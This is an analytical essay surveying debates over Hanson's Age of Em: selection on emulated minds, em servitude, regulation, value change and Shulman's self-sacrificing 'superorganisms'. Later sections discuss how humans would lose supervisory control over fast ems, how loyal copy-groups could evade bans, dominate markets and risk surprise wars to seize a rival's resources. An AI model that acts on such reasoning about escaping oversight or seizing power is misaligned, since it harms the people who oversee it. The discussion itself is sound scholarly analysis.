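| Advantage per doubling (s) | Doublings to go from 1% to half | Time, with two-week doublings | Time, with one-month doublings | Share after two years of one-month doublings |
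|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 232 | 9 years | 19 years | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 25 | 1 year | 2 years | 45% |
| 1 | 7 | 3 months | 7 months | over 99% |

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says the em era would last "a year or two". A trait with a 2% advantage would hardly spread in that time, even with two-week doublings, but one with a 20% advantage could become typical. The model therefore supports predictions about traits that greatly affect how many copies an em has, such as willingness to work for a fifth of the usual wage, but not about slight differences in temperament.

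Caplan thinks the growth rates are absurd. He expects shortages, regulations and other bottlenecks to prevent the economy from doubling even once a year. If it kept doubling about every fifteen years, as it does now, 25 doublings would take nearly four centuries. But the mix of types could change even without growth if employers kept replacing old copies with new ones. Each complete round of replacement could change the mix as much as a doubling.

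Employers could also skip the gradual process. *Book Review* gives the example of Google filling a thousand programming jobs with a thousand copies of one hard-working person. If she was one of a thousand candidates, that single decision raises her share of the jobs from 0.1% to 100%. Hanson likewise expects investors to look for the few capable people with the "most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. Employers and investors could only select this way for traits that a trial reveals. They could quickly measure how fast a programmer works, but not whether she will lose interest in programming after thirty subjective years, so traits of the second kind would spread at the slower pace in the table.

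Selection also seems slower to a fast em. At 1,000 times human speed, an em experiences a month as about 83 years, so it might change its mind several times between one doubling and the next.

### Values built around work

Competition favors ems that work long hours, because an em has to pay for its hardware whether it is working or playing. If a subjective day costs $100, an em that works 12 hours a day must earn $8.33 an hour to break even. An em that works eight hours must earn $12.50, so it can compete only if it gets 50% more done per hour.

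Hanson points out that humans have worked such hours before. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and a 12-hour day with one day off in seven comes to 72. He takes this as evidence that ems could work very long hours and still be recognisably human. It is good evidence for that, but it doesn't show that ems would enjoy working so much. Many of those men presumably did so because their families needed the money.

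Contentment would spread if it affected which ems were copied. An em who hates working 12 hours a day has a strong reason to refuse to be copied, while one who finds the same life satisfying will agree. As long as ems can refuse, selection favours those who like the work or at least don't miss their leisure much. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists his reasons for thinking the outcome uncertain. Selection would favour people who like working, and ems would be free of some causes of unhappiness, such as injury, but happiness would last under competition only if happy workers did better work.

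Hanson expects some leisure to survive selection. He thinks selection favours ems whose choices give their line of copies the highest long-term return on investment, and rest can raise that return. Such ems would give up "frills", his term for consumption that adds less to long-term productivity than it costs. In *Alexander on Age of Em* he argues that much behaviour that looks idle is productive. Workers who take breaks get more done, people whose minds wander notice problems and opportunities outside the immediate task, and those who attend to office politics often do better than those who attend only to their work. Even love and sex help people form useful relationships.

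In a passage that Hanson quotes, Alexander expects ems to end up with no thoughts except about their current task. Hanson replies that Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long, careful essays, is exactly the kind of worker an em economy would copy. This is a good answer for jobs like Alexander's, which require judgement and years of experience. It is weaker for short tasks, because an employer can make each new copy from the saved state of a rested worker, and a copy that exists for an hour needs no hobbies even if its original does.

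Speeding up an em during its holidays would not make leisure cheaper if hardware costs rise in proportion to speed. Alexander suggests running an em a thousand times faster for its week off, so that it returns to work after ten minutes. Those ten minutes would then cost as much as a week at normal speed, and an em that didn't want the holiday would still be cheaper to employ.

Competition also selects for clans that want to make copies whenever the copies can pay for themselves, and only then. Suppose the hardware for each copy costs 100 a year. If a copy can earn 150, a clan that refuses to make any gives up 50 a year for each copy it could have made. If a copy can earn only 95, a clan that makes them anyway, because it likes having more of itself, loses 5 a year on each one. It grows for a while and then runs out of money.

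Competition also selects for certain attitudes to risk. Suppose a new copy costs 100 to set up and has a 5% chance of earning 3,000, but otherwise earns nothing and has to stop. On average it earns 150. A clan that makes one such copy will probably lose its money, but a clan that makes a hundred in separate lines of business will probably come out ahead, and the chance that all of them fail is less than 1%. A clan that refuses such chances will fall behind, but one that repeatedly stakes all its wealth on a single venture will eventually lose everything. Hanson concludes that evolution would favour ems who are nearly indifferent to risk over the long run but cautious about the share of their wealth they stake at once.

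### Who decides about copying

So far the lawyer has decided for herself whether to make copies. If an employer owns her file, the lowest wage she would accept no longer matters. The employer pays only the 100 for hardware, so he can copy any of the lawyers, including those who would have wanted 500. He will choose whichever one does the most work under his orders, which selects for obedience rather than willingness to accept a low wage.

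In *The Age of Em*, Hanson says there is no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves, though he doesn't claim that they wouldn't be. Caplan argued in July 2016 that a large majority of ems would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He says most people would not see ems as human, and neither would the law. Humans would at first control whose brains they copied and how the copies lived, and they would pick docile people out of self-interest. Masters in the past had an incentive to treat slaves better because they couldn't tell how much each slave was able to do. An owner of ems could find out by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, and could then threaten every other copy with horrible pain if it did less. Caplan sees little reason for human control to weaken later, since ems bred for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

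The step about information is the most original. If a master kills every slave whose output is below the 90th percentile, he loses 90% of his workforce, many of whom were doing their best. When all the workers are copies of one person, he knows what each can do, so he rarely has to punish anyone who is trying. Hanson had replied that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. Caplan answered that researchers have mostly studied workers who can quit, and cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and quickly built a bomb. But American scientists had already built one without that threat, so the example shows that people can do difficult work under terror, but not that terror improves their work.

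Hanson and Caplan both accept that a competitive em economy would select the people, training and working habits that produce the most per subjective minute. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says the best evidence of what these workers would be like is therefore the most productive people alive today, and that the ones he knows aren't remotely robot-like. But these people can all quit, so we can learn little from them about how equally talented people would work if they couldn't.

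Hanson then read some of the research on slavery and summarised it in *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias. He describes four ways of dividing control over a worker's actions, income and pain. The table leaves out the one in which an owner sells that control back to the worker or her associates, and adds free labour for comparison. Its last column shows which trait each arrangement would probably favour in ems.

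| Arrangement | How it works | Trait it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | The worker can leave and decides about her own copies. | Willingness to live on a low wage |
| Debt | She chooses her own job but has to repay a loan. | Reliability in paying |
| Mixed control | An owner leaves the details to her, rarely uses pain and lets her keep some of what she earns. | Initiative combined with loyalty |
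| Full control | An owner dictates her actions and threatens pain, as on a galley or a plantation. | Obedience |

Hanson thinks full control would be inefficient for most em jobs because they would be complex and depend on motivation. Debt or mixed control would suit them better, and he doubts that either works much better when the worker is a slave. He also notes that docile people tend to be more neurotic, meaning prone to anxiety and distress, which makes them less productive. But this is only an average tendency, and an owner would need to find just one person who was both docile and calm.

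Hanson's historical numbers are less certain. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objects that parts of Hanson's review are wrong or disputable, including the statement that slaves made up about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. In 1860, slaves were about a third of the population of the slaveholding states. The exact share matters little for ems, as Hanson partly explains. If the law allowed slavery and one productive em were enslaved, copies of that em could fill every job for which slavery was efficient.

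Consent to the scan would give limited protection. In *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that because the first scans would kill the people scanned, those people must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. That applies to the first generation, but later a person who cared nothing for his copies might sell them on any terms. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* notes that such people probably exist already. Their copies would make poor slaves, however, because they would inherit the same selfishness and care a great deal about their own treatment.

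Low wages would also make owning ems less profitable. A reader of *The Future of Slavery* makes this point using the economist Evsey Domar's model, in which masters gain little from slaves when free workers earn barely more than subsistence. In the lawyer example, a free copy costs 110 and a slave costs 100. If servitude reduces the slave's output by more than about 9%, or if guarding her costs more than 10, hiring a free copy would be more profitable. But before wages fall, a free lawyer costs 500, and owning one would be profitable even if she did only a quarter as much work. The incentive to enslave ems would therefore be strongest at the start, and legal protection would matter most then.

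Human owners would also struggle to supervise ems that ran much faster than they did. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's July post, calculates that an owner who checked once a day would see an ordinary em worker about once every three or four years of the worker's life, roughly as often as shipowners heard from sailors on the longest voyages a few centuries ago. For the fastest em managers, millennia could pass between checks. Firms would have to let em managers make decisions, and McCluskey expects these managers to sympathise with em workers. This is the best objection to Caplan's claim that human control would last. It is a weaker objection to the claim that ems would live in servitude, because em owners or loyal em overseers could run as fast as the workers they watched.

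### Taxes, quotas and shorter hours

Most of these results assume that no government limits copying or working hours. Hughes attacked that assumption in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, which calls Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". They argued about the scenario by email in 2006, and a journal published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Hanson said he was forecasting the scenario, not recommending it. Hughes wanted laws that would limit the working week to 50 hours, reserve at least 30% of each upload's computing time for its own purposes and ban drugs or chips that make workers loyal. He also favoured redistribution from rich to poor and limits on copying.

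A law reserving 30% of computing time for leisure would raise the hardware cost of a full year's work from 100 to 143. If everyone obeyed, ems who wanted less leisure than the law required would gain no advantage from that preference. A minimum wage of 500 would remove the advantage of accepting 110, so employers would choose the most capable lawyer among those willing to work for 500.

Hanson recommended in 1994 that governments feeling they had to act should tax uploads and copies rather than ban them, and compensate the people who lost out. Suppose the tax is 50 per copy. The lawyer who needs 110 now asks for 160, and everyone else asks for 550. There are fewer copies, but she is still the cheapest and supplies nearly all of them. Such a tax would reduce the em population without changing what kind of em competition favoured. Hanson agrees in the debate that to prevent selection altogether,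 a government would have to severely limit the number of copies of each upload.

Hanson's main objection to strong regulation is that people would evade it. In his example, the hardware for an upload costs $1 a year, the legal wage is $100, and an upload called John Smith needs 10,000 workers for a new business. Hiring them legally would cost him $1,000,000 a year. Secretly making 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies would be unlikely to report him. The reward for cheating therefore rises with the gap between the legal wage and the cost of hardware. To catch him, inspectors might have to examine every computer that could run an upload efficiently, and every country would have to enforce the same rule. Hanson could not imagine regulation raising wages to more than about ten times their unregulated level, though that limit is a guess.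 Partial enforcement could also favour uploads who are willing to break the law.

Hughes agreed that enforcement would have to be global. He answered the objection about cost by comparing computer surveillance to traffic enforcement. He broke the speed limit on his commute every day but had received only two tickets in ten years, because police patrols are expensive. Automatic trackers could catch every speeding driver cheaply. Computer surveillance might also become cheap, and voters could then decide how much of it to tolerate.

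The two also disagreed about whether such limits would be kind. Hughes holds that people who don't yet exist have no rights, so preventing copies wrongs nobody. Hanson leans towards counting possible people, and he counts the loss of lives worth living against raising wages by preventing most uploads from existing. He also asked whom Hughes meant by the poor, since a clan of a million copies might have very little per member and still be extremely rich as a clan.

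A proposal in the comments on *Superintelligence 18* would treat each clan as a single citizen, with a fixed number of votes, a basic income and responsibility for supporting its own copies. This would protect cautious clans from poverty, provided that some authority stopped other clans from taking their share. It would not keep the population balanced between clans, however. If two clans each live only on a basic income of 1,000 a year, and one supports two members in comfort while the other supports nine at 110 each, the second makes up 82% of their combined population despite having the same income and number of votes.

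## Whether emulations would return to the values of poorer and older societies

Competition favours people who will accept low pay, but after they have been copied as ems, poverty might also change what they want and the norms they teach and enforce on one another. Hanson expects poor ems to become less like the rich, liberal societies that would probably build them and more like the farming societies that came before. He bases this prediction on a theory about the ways of life of foragers, who hunted and gathered in small bands; farmers, who began to displace them about ten thousand years ago; and industrial people of the last few centuries.

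### The argument from poverty

Hanson developed the theory in blog posts in 2010 and used it in *The Age of Em*. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans lived as foragers for far longer than they have farmed, so forager ways, such as equality and leisure, still feel natural to them.
2. Farming required behaviour that felt unnatural, and farming societies produced it through religion, honour, conformity and fear.
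3. These pressures work less well on rich people, who have less to fear.
4. As industry made people richer, they drifted back towards forager values.
5. Most ems would earn little more than subsistence wages.
6. The old pressures would therefore work on ems again, and ems would return to farmer values.

According to *Our Past*, a collection of the 2010 posts, greater self-control seems to have been a key part of the change to farming. Another post, quoted in *Liberals versus conservatives?*, makes an exception to the fourth premise for school and work, where rich people still put up with orders and ranking because industry could not produce its wealth without them. If that is right, ems who worked 12 hours a day would spend most of their waking lives under farmer-like rules even if their private values stayed liberal.

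Oesterheld quotes the passages of the book in which Hanson describes what farmer-like ems would value:

- Authority: they would accept it more readily, including hereditary elites and ranking by sex, age and class.
- Inequality: they would envy less, mind material inequality less and push less for sharing.
- Religion: they would value it more, along with patriotism, marriage, honour and self-sacrifice.
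- Tolerance: they would value it less, enforce more conformity, and be less troubled by violence towards foreigners, children, slaves and animals.
- Leisure: they would prize hard work and self-control over pleasure, novelty, travel, art, music and stories.

Hanson's post *Forage vs Farm Future* adds an argument that doesn't depend on the third premise. Neither foragers nor farmers had habits that would suit an em economy, but farmers had found ways to make people do very unnatural things quite quickly. Ems might use the same tools for new purposes, for example by keeping farmers' stoicism and self-sacrifice but dropping their love of land and sexual monogamy. Hanson suggests that religious ems might find it easier to accept deletion when a more efficient version replaced them. One reader doubted this, because religious people might fear damnation. A religion could presumably teach ems either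 attitude, so the prediction depends on which teaching would spread.

### What the value surveys measure

Hanson infers the link between wealth and values from comparisons between countries. He cites a 2010 article by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel that uses the World Values Survey. Since 1981, the survey's researchers have asked national samples, usually of at least 1,000 adults, questions such as how important God is in their lives, whether homosexuality is ever justifiable and whether most people can be trusted.

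Inglehart and Welzel place each country on two scales. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, national pride and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance, trust and taking part in politics. Richer countries tend to be more secular and to score higher on self-expression. The World Values Survey, which they used, has completed two more waves since their 2010 article, and the later one, from 2017 to 2022, covered more than 60 countries.

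Hanson also cites a 2012 study by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and colleagues, which gives much weaker support. They divided human values into 19 kinds, such as security, tradition and achievement, and tested the scheme on 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. They wanted to learn whether people distinguish these values and how the values relate to one another. Ten countries are too few to show much about how national wealth affects values.

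Hanson expects ems to resemble people in poor nations, because ems would be poor, and people in Eastern nations, because Eastern economies were growing faster and dense cities may favour Eastern cultures. From these two comparisons, he infers that ems would value technology, money, hard work and state intervention. He is less confident that they would value achievement, thrift, authority and the protection of local jobs.

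Poor countries tend to be religious, but China and Japan are among the most secular countries in the survey. People there prize hard work without being very religious, so ems could acquire some farmer values without the rest. Support for state intervention is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim that farmer-like ems would push less for redistribution.

Caplan disputes the political labels. He says on Econlib that income and conservatism have almost no correlation, because rich people and rich societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson replied that he explained what he meant by "conservative" and cited strong correlations between the wealth and culture of nations. Both could be right, because an average that combines social and economic views can hide a strong pattern in each.

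Hanson tried a more direct test in *Staying Like Foragers*, a 2026 post. He asked three AI language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and to score each change as a move towards forager ways, towards farmer ways, or neither. Of the changes the models could classify, 89% of those in the last century went towards forager ways, compared with 59% and 65% in the two centuries before that and 37% from 1400 to 1726.

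The timing roughly fits his theory, but the test is weak. The same models chose the changes and scored them, and they may have learned similar accounts of history from similar texts. The test also gives no evidence that wealth caused the changes. Hanson says that better communication and more education help to explain the recent trend. Ems would be highly educated and in constant contact with one another, so both would push them towards forager ways while poverty pushed them back.

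### Income, security or upbringing

The prediction depends most on the third premise, that poverty makes people respond to farmer pressures. In the surveyed countries, low income usually comes with hunger, disease and poor schooling. Ems would have only the low income, so predicting their values requires knowing which of these conditions makes people respond to those pressures.

An em's income is hard to compare with a human's, because an em could live in comfort and still have little money left after paying for its hardware. Virtual surroundings would be cheap, so even a poor em could live in a virtual mansion. Hanson adds that ems would suffer less from low status than poor people do today, because nearly everyone they knew would be poor too.

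Inglehart argues in *Cultural Evolution* that people's values depend on how secure their survival is. When survival is in doubt, people tend to unite behind a strong leader and against outsiders, which he calls the Authoritarian Reflex. On this view, an em's contract could matter more than its wage. An em that was sure of a slow retirement might keep its liberal values because its survival would be secure, even if it had little money. A redundant programmer in Shulman's example, who expected eviction, would have good reason to want a strong leader.

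People's values may depend on how much danger they feel as well as how much they face. In *Evolutionary Modernization and Cultural Change* (2018), Inglehart criticises older theories of modernisation for concentrating on what people think and neglecting emotion and experience. An em that knows its wages might stop, but has never gone hungry, might respond less strongly than a peasant who has lived through a famine.

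Upbringing is a bigger problem for the prediction. Inglehart has long argued that people form their basic values largely before adulthood and keep much of them afterward. If so, a country's values can change even when few adults change their minds, because generations that grew up richer replace older ones. Ems would mostly be copies of adults, probably from rich societies. A pay cut at 45 would do little to change the values they had formed by 20.

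In *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, Hanson instead says the research suggests that the same people change their values over time, largely because they get richer. He infers that people are built to favour one set of values when they are poor and another when they are rich. If this depends on present wealth, newly poor ems could change their values within a few subjective years. But the World Values Survey questions new people in each wave, so it cannot track how one person's values change with their wealth. The best evidence would come from studies that follow the same adults as they lose or gain a great deal of money.

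Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, offers a theory that gives wealth no direct role. He argues that a society's source of energy limits which kinds of society can succeed, and that each kind rewards different values. Farming rewarded hierarchy because large farming societies needed it. An em economy would run on electricity and factories, so on Morris's account ems would have no particular reason to become like farmers. They would acquire whatever values made an em economy work, which might resemble farmer values in some respects and be new in others.

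Hanson responds to the problem of liberal founders in *How Culturally Plastic?*, arguing that whenever an old era's values have conflicted with a new era's key activities, the old values have given way. This is a good reason to expect ems to give up values that would prevent copying or long hours, but no reason to expect them to give up music or equality between the sexes, which would interfere much less with their work.

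Hard work is the most likely of the traits Hanson predicts, because competition for jobs would favour it whatever happened to the culture. Acceptance of authority is less certain and probably depends on how secure ems felt. Intolerance and respect for hereditary elites are even less certain, because Hanson expects them mainly on the grounds that they accompanied hard work in the past.

The theory also applies to biological humans, who in Hanson's scenario would own much of the em economy. On Econlib, Caplan asks how sudden wealth would affect their religion and politics. By Hanson's reasoning, it should push them further towards forager values and make them more egalitarian, while the ems working for them would become more comfortable with rank.

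### Whether people have changed at all

Caplan's more basic objection is that Hanson exaggerates how much people have changed. He writes on Econlib that he finds Shakespeare's characters at least as credible as those in modern fiction, and that ancient Roman historians make at least as much sense to him as modern ones. He sees human nature as largely constant across history and cultures. If he is right, the move from farming to industry changed people less than Hanson thinks, and a move to an em economy might change them less too.

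In the reply that Caplan reproduces, Hanson answers eight of Caplan's ten criticisms but not this one. His later summary of the debate, on Overcoming Bias, doesn't list it among Caplan's three main points either. But the idea of a built-in condition is an answer of sorts. If everyone inherits the same tendency to hold one set of values when poor and another when rich, values can change greatly while human nature stays the same.

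Caplan's examples show that modern readers can understand people from the past, but not that they share those people's values. In *Romeo and Juliet*, Juliet's father threatens to throw her into the street for refusing the husband he has chosen. Most modern viewers easily understand his anger but would deny that he had any right to choose. *Superintelligence 18* also notes that foragers who lived beside farmers often strongly criticised farmer culture, and that farmers did the same to industrial culture. Both groups presumably understood the other culture well enough to disagree with it.

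Still, Caplan's objection usefully limits the prediction. Under the theory, farmer-like ems would be comprehensible, since farmers were human and left plays, laws and letters that people understand today.

### Older workers without children

Hanson expects most ems to be near a peak productive age of 40 to 50 or more, so he also draws on research about older people. According to Oesterheld, Hanson notes that 50-year-olds tend to support war less than younger people do, and that older people associate happiness more with peacefulness and less with excitement. The first finding conflicts with the farmer theory, which predicts that ems would be more comfortable with war. Hanson doesn't offer a way to decide which influence would be stronger.

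Comparing 50-year-olds with 20-year-olds also mixes several causes. The older group was born earlier, remembers different wars, and has older bodies and brains. If 50-year-olds oppose war because of one they remember, the finding would apply only to ems who share that memory. If they oppose it because their hormones have changed, whether the finding applies to an em would depend on whether its makers reproduced that change.

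Age could also affect the whole culture. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson says that schools brought young elites together and created youth cultures, which have driven rapid changes in core values over the last century. A population of mostly middle-aged workers would have much less youth culture, so its values might change more slowly in any direction, including back towards those of farmers.

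Most ems would have no children, and Oesterheld suggests that this could make them more compassionate towards others. He cites a 2014 study by Michael Gilead and Nira Liberman, which found that people who have caregiving in mind become more biased against another group that seems to threaten their own. This result is narrower than Oesterheld's claim, because people who never think about caregiving might avoid this particular bias without being any kinder in general.

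Many people scanned in their forties would be parents, and their emulations would remember their children and want to protect them. An emulation could also feel protective towards its copies or team. If this feeling works like parental care, even a childless emulation could become hostile to strangers who threatened its group.

### Animals, nature and other people's suffering

Oesterheld's notes go on to ask what ems would care about morally. The table gives his main inferences and what supports each of them.

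| Subject | What he expects | His reason | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | More concern | Ems would not eat animals or test drugs on them | A psychological theory, applied to ems by guesswork |
| Nature | Less concern | Ems could visit virtual parks and would not fear that its loss would kill them | One cited work on why people value nature |
| Others' suffering | Less concern | Ems would suffer little themselves | A guess that people who suffer care more about suffering |
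| Strangers | More compassion | Most ems would have no children | One study |
| Giving to others | Less of it | Ems would work longer for less pay | Hanson's scenario of low wages |
| Ethical causes | Less involvement | Ems would find meaning in the jobs they were created to do | A guess that Oesterheld marks with "maybe" |

The argument about animals uses the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs and actions conflict and often change the belief to suit the action. Someone who eats meat has a motive to think that animals matter little. An em would lose that motive, but not automatically the belief. An em scanned at 45 would have had decades to get used to that belief, and might seldom meet an animal that could change its mind. The farmer theory instead predicts that ems would be less troubled by violence towards animals.

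Oesterheld says his conclusion about nature holds only if fear for their own survival is a main reason people protect it. Many people also love particular places or think that a forest has value in itself, and their emulations would start with the same feelings. Virtual parks could keep those feelings alive or make the real forest seem unnecessary.

The prediction about suffering relies on Hanson's expectation that makers could control ems' surroundings, and even their brains, well enough to prevent most pain. If Caplan is right that owners would threaten ems with pain, ems would know much about suffering, and by Oesterheld's reasoning they would care about it more. Even comfortable ems would remember the illnesses and bereavements of the people who were scanned. Oesterheld also mentions that small edits could make ems more thoughtful and friendly.

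Ems might support different charities even if they were as generous as people are now. Oesterheld notes that an em society may have less need for schools, hospitals and gifts to the poor, the traditional objects of charity. A clan might also give on behalf of its members, even if each could spare very little.

Oesterheld's warning that such arguments should shift probabilities by only a few percentage points applies to this whole list. Someone who thought it equally likely that ems would care more or less about animals than humans do might move from 50% to 53% after reading him. He is this cautious partly because he expects more regulation than Hanson does. He also wanted to apply the conclusions to civilisations elsewhere, which is even harder than predicting what ems would value on Earth.

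His limit seems right for animals and nature, where there are plausible arguments on both sides. It may be too strict for giving, at least within Hanson's scenario. An em that earned 101 and paid 100 for its hardware could give away at most 1% of its income, however generous it was.

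## Whether copies of one mind would merge into self-sacrificing groups

An em that can spare only 1% of its income could still help its copies by agreeing to be deleted whenever the group would gain from it. Shulman calls a group of related emulations whose members would do this a superorganism. In a January 2010 talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared such groups to social insects and to the cells of an animal's body. Unlike an ant, which has few plans to give up, a member of a superorganism would have a human's memories and ambitions and would have to rank them below the group's aims.

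In his paper of the same year, Shulman argues that self-sacrificing groups of copies would be much more productive than ordinary emulations, that some people's emulations would be willing to form them, and that competition would then make their members the majority.

### What a group gains when its members accept deletion

Shulman's idea of restarting a worker from its most productive moment would mean deleting a copy after every short job. For a longer job, an em would first learn what it needed to know. A lawyer might spend three days reading the files on a merger and then sleep well. The next morning, the group would save her state and start a separate copy to draft each clause.

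The earlier example of an em that works 10.8 hours in a 24-hour day gives a rough idea of the gain. A copy that never sleeps or rests does 2.2 times as much work on the same hardware. If an hour of its best work is also worth two average hours, the group gets about 4.4 times as much work.

Shulman thinks better training could be worth even more, because its benefits accumulate. Suppose a clan uses 1,000 years of hardware time to train 1,000 copies of one lawyer for a year, each by a different method, and keeps only the best copy. If a million copies of that copy then work for a year each, a 1% improvement adds 10,000 years' worth of work. When wages are near subsistence, that work is worth about ten times what the experiment cost. The next round starts from the improved copy, and fifty rounds of 1% compound to a 64% improvement.

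If the 999 losers refuse to be deleted, running them at full speed for another fifty years would take about 50,000 years of hardware time, five times the gain from one round. Retiring them at a thousandth of human speed would take only about 50 years. Training experiments therefore do not need members who accept deletion, provided that the losers accept a slow retirement. Most spurs doing hour-long jobs, however, could not earn enough for even a slow retirement.

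A group could also test the loyalties of one saved state thoroughly and then run any number of copies with the same motives. Shulman expects this to help clans profit from their research. Suppose a clan has paid to develop lawyers who do twice the normal amount of work, hardware costs 100 a year for each copy, and rivals charge 110 for a normal year's output. The clan can charge almost 220 a year for each copy and make a profit of nearly 120. If the copies multiplied freely, they would compete with one another until the price of a copy's yearly work fell to 110 and the profit to 10, too little to pay for much research.

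Patents might prevent this, but Shulman thinks firms would have far more reason to pirate ems than to pirate any program today, because labour makes up so much of their costs. Members of a superorganism would hold back without a court order. Outsiders could still steal a copy, but they would then have to get work out of a mind loyal to someone else.

### Why members might agree

Ems could accept deletion for different reasons. Some would believe they survive as long as a close copy does. Others might think deletion kills them but accept it for something they value more than their own lives. Shulman gives the example of a soldier who would die for her country. She might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on with her life's projects. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible might accept deletion in favor of a copy that would do more.

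Even an em that cares only about its own future selves has a reason to make them loyal to one another. Suppose A is about to become B and C, and cares equally about both. Later, B will have the chance to give up 1 unit so that C gains 3. A wants B to do it, because her successors would be 2 units better off in total, but a selfish B would refuse. A can prevent that refusal by training herself to care about her copies before she makes any. But she gains nothing by making B and C loyal to D, a copy-sibling she already has. A group that formed this way would therefore include only the descendants of whoever first did the training.

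Copies with identical minds might still disagree. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Shulman co-wrote, notes that humans' goals are partly about themselves, so copies that each pursue their own happiness could come into conflict. A commenter on Hanson's reply to Shulman similarly observed that a clan would gain little from shared values if those values put the individual first. Experience could make the problem worse, because an em that gives something up for a copy remembers the loss, while the copy remembers benefiting from it.

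*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that makers might overcome this by modifying emulations to be more devoted, or by controlling them through strong institutions. So copying alone would probably not produce a superorganism. Someone would also have to choose unusually willing people to copy, train the copies, or both.

### How competition would spread such groups

Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a modest productivity advantage can be enough for superorganisms to displace ordinary ems. Suppose hardware costs 100 a year, an ordinary em produces 101, and a member of a superorganism produces 120. The superorganism can offer 110 for the hardware and still make a profit. The ordinary em cannot match that offer and has to retire or stop running. Shulman concludes that some kind of superorganism could easily dominate an unregulated market.

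A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman thinks it might need em police to enforce the ban, and the police might have to belong to a superorganism to keep their values fixed. The ban could also slow economic growth. If two countries' economies start out equal, and one doubles every four weeks and the other every five, the first is about six times as large after a year. The slower country might drop its ban to keep up, or the faster one might spread its values, by force if necessary.

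Shulman also thinks superorganisms would be more willing to go to war. He imagines two powers, either of which could completely destroy the other in a surprise attack, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. A citizen of the attacking country would have a 90% chance of dying. If she cared only about her own future, she should support the attack only if life after victory would be worth more than ten times as much to her as life in peace.

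A superorganism would see the same losses as copies it could replace. If its population doubled every month, it would recover from a 90% loss in about 3.3 months, and it would also have the defeated power's resources. Shulman says the losses would be no worse for it than the everyday deletion and replacement of copies.

The contrast is less sharp if self-concerned ems keep saved states somewhere safe. Those who think of restarting as survival would lose only their most recent experiences if they were killed. Leaders can also start wars without their citizens' consent, especially if they expect to be among the surviving 10%. And a superorganism would have to be very confident that its attack would work, because a failed attack might destroy every copy, and groups that repeatedly take such risks don't last. This holds even if it has half the world's resources in peace and would have all of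 them after a victory, in which case it gains on average from any attack with a better than even chance of success. A rival could therefore still deter it by threatening all of its copies, including the stored ones.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias, October 2011). He separates a narrow argument about ems from a general argument that evolution leads to superorganisms because sharing values has few drawbacks and coordination has large benefits. He rejects the general argument and thinks the narrow one supports only somewhat larger groups.

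Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that could easily be stored in every part of a large system. He doubts that values can be separated so easily from the rest of a large mind. As the parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. *AGI and Lock-in* supports his doubt about separating values, since it describes human values as spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. But Shulman's method doesn't require a separate file, because the group copies the whole mind and replaces each copy before it changes much.

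Hanson's next objection is that copies working at different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to combine in one mind. If a group keeps restarting everyone from a single template, it has to choose the em that is best on average, and that em may be much worse at each job than the best specialist. The group also loses whatever its copies discover but cannot write down.

A superorganism could respond by keeping a separate template for each job, all descended from one loyal em, but it would then have to test each template. If testing takes the equivalent of ten years of one worker's output, the burden is negligible for a speciality with a million workers but amounts to two years per worker for a speciality with five. Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger for rare specialities than for mass labour.

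Hanson also expects that making human minds even more loyal would make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams.

This objection is weaker because human ancestors did not live among copies of themselves. A tendency to help relatives can spread if r × B > C, where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. For identical copies r is 1, so the benefit need only exceed the cost. The same is true of most cells in an animal's body, many of which die for its sake. Evolution may have given humans the degree of loyalty that suited siblings and neighbours, rather than the most that a flexible mind can have. Hanson could still be right about the tradeoff, since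 nobody has tried to raise human loyalty that far.

Hanson's best argument is that contracts and property can achieve most of the same gains. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, and better farmers could replace them without the two groups loving each other. An em can agree before it exists to start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay. Selection would favour ems that accept such terms peacefully, but accepting them requires much less than devotion to a group. Ems would need property law anyway to protect them from other clans, and Hanson thinks applying the same law within a clan would take little extra effort.

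Contracts would work well for short jobs, because the owner of the hardware can end the program on time even if the copy changes its mind. They would work less well where no court has power over both sides, as in the war Shulman describes.

Finally, Hanson points out that the parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family or species do, and that teams and firms share them more closely than nations. Even perfect agreement on values does not guarantee coordination. A hundred rescuers with the same aim may all search the same building if nobody tells them where the others are. Hanson accepts that all the workers in an occupation might be copies of one intensively trained em, and that they would find it easier to agree, but he sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

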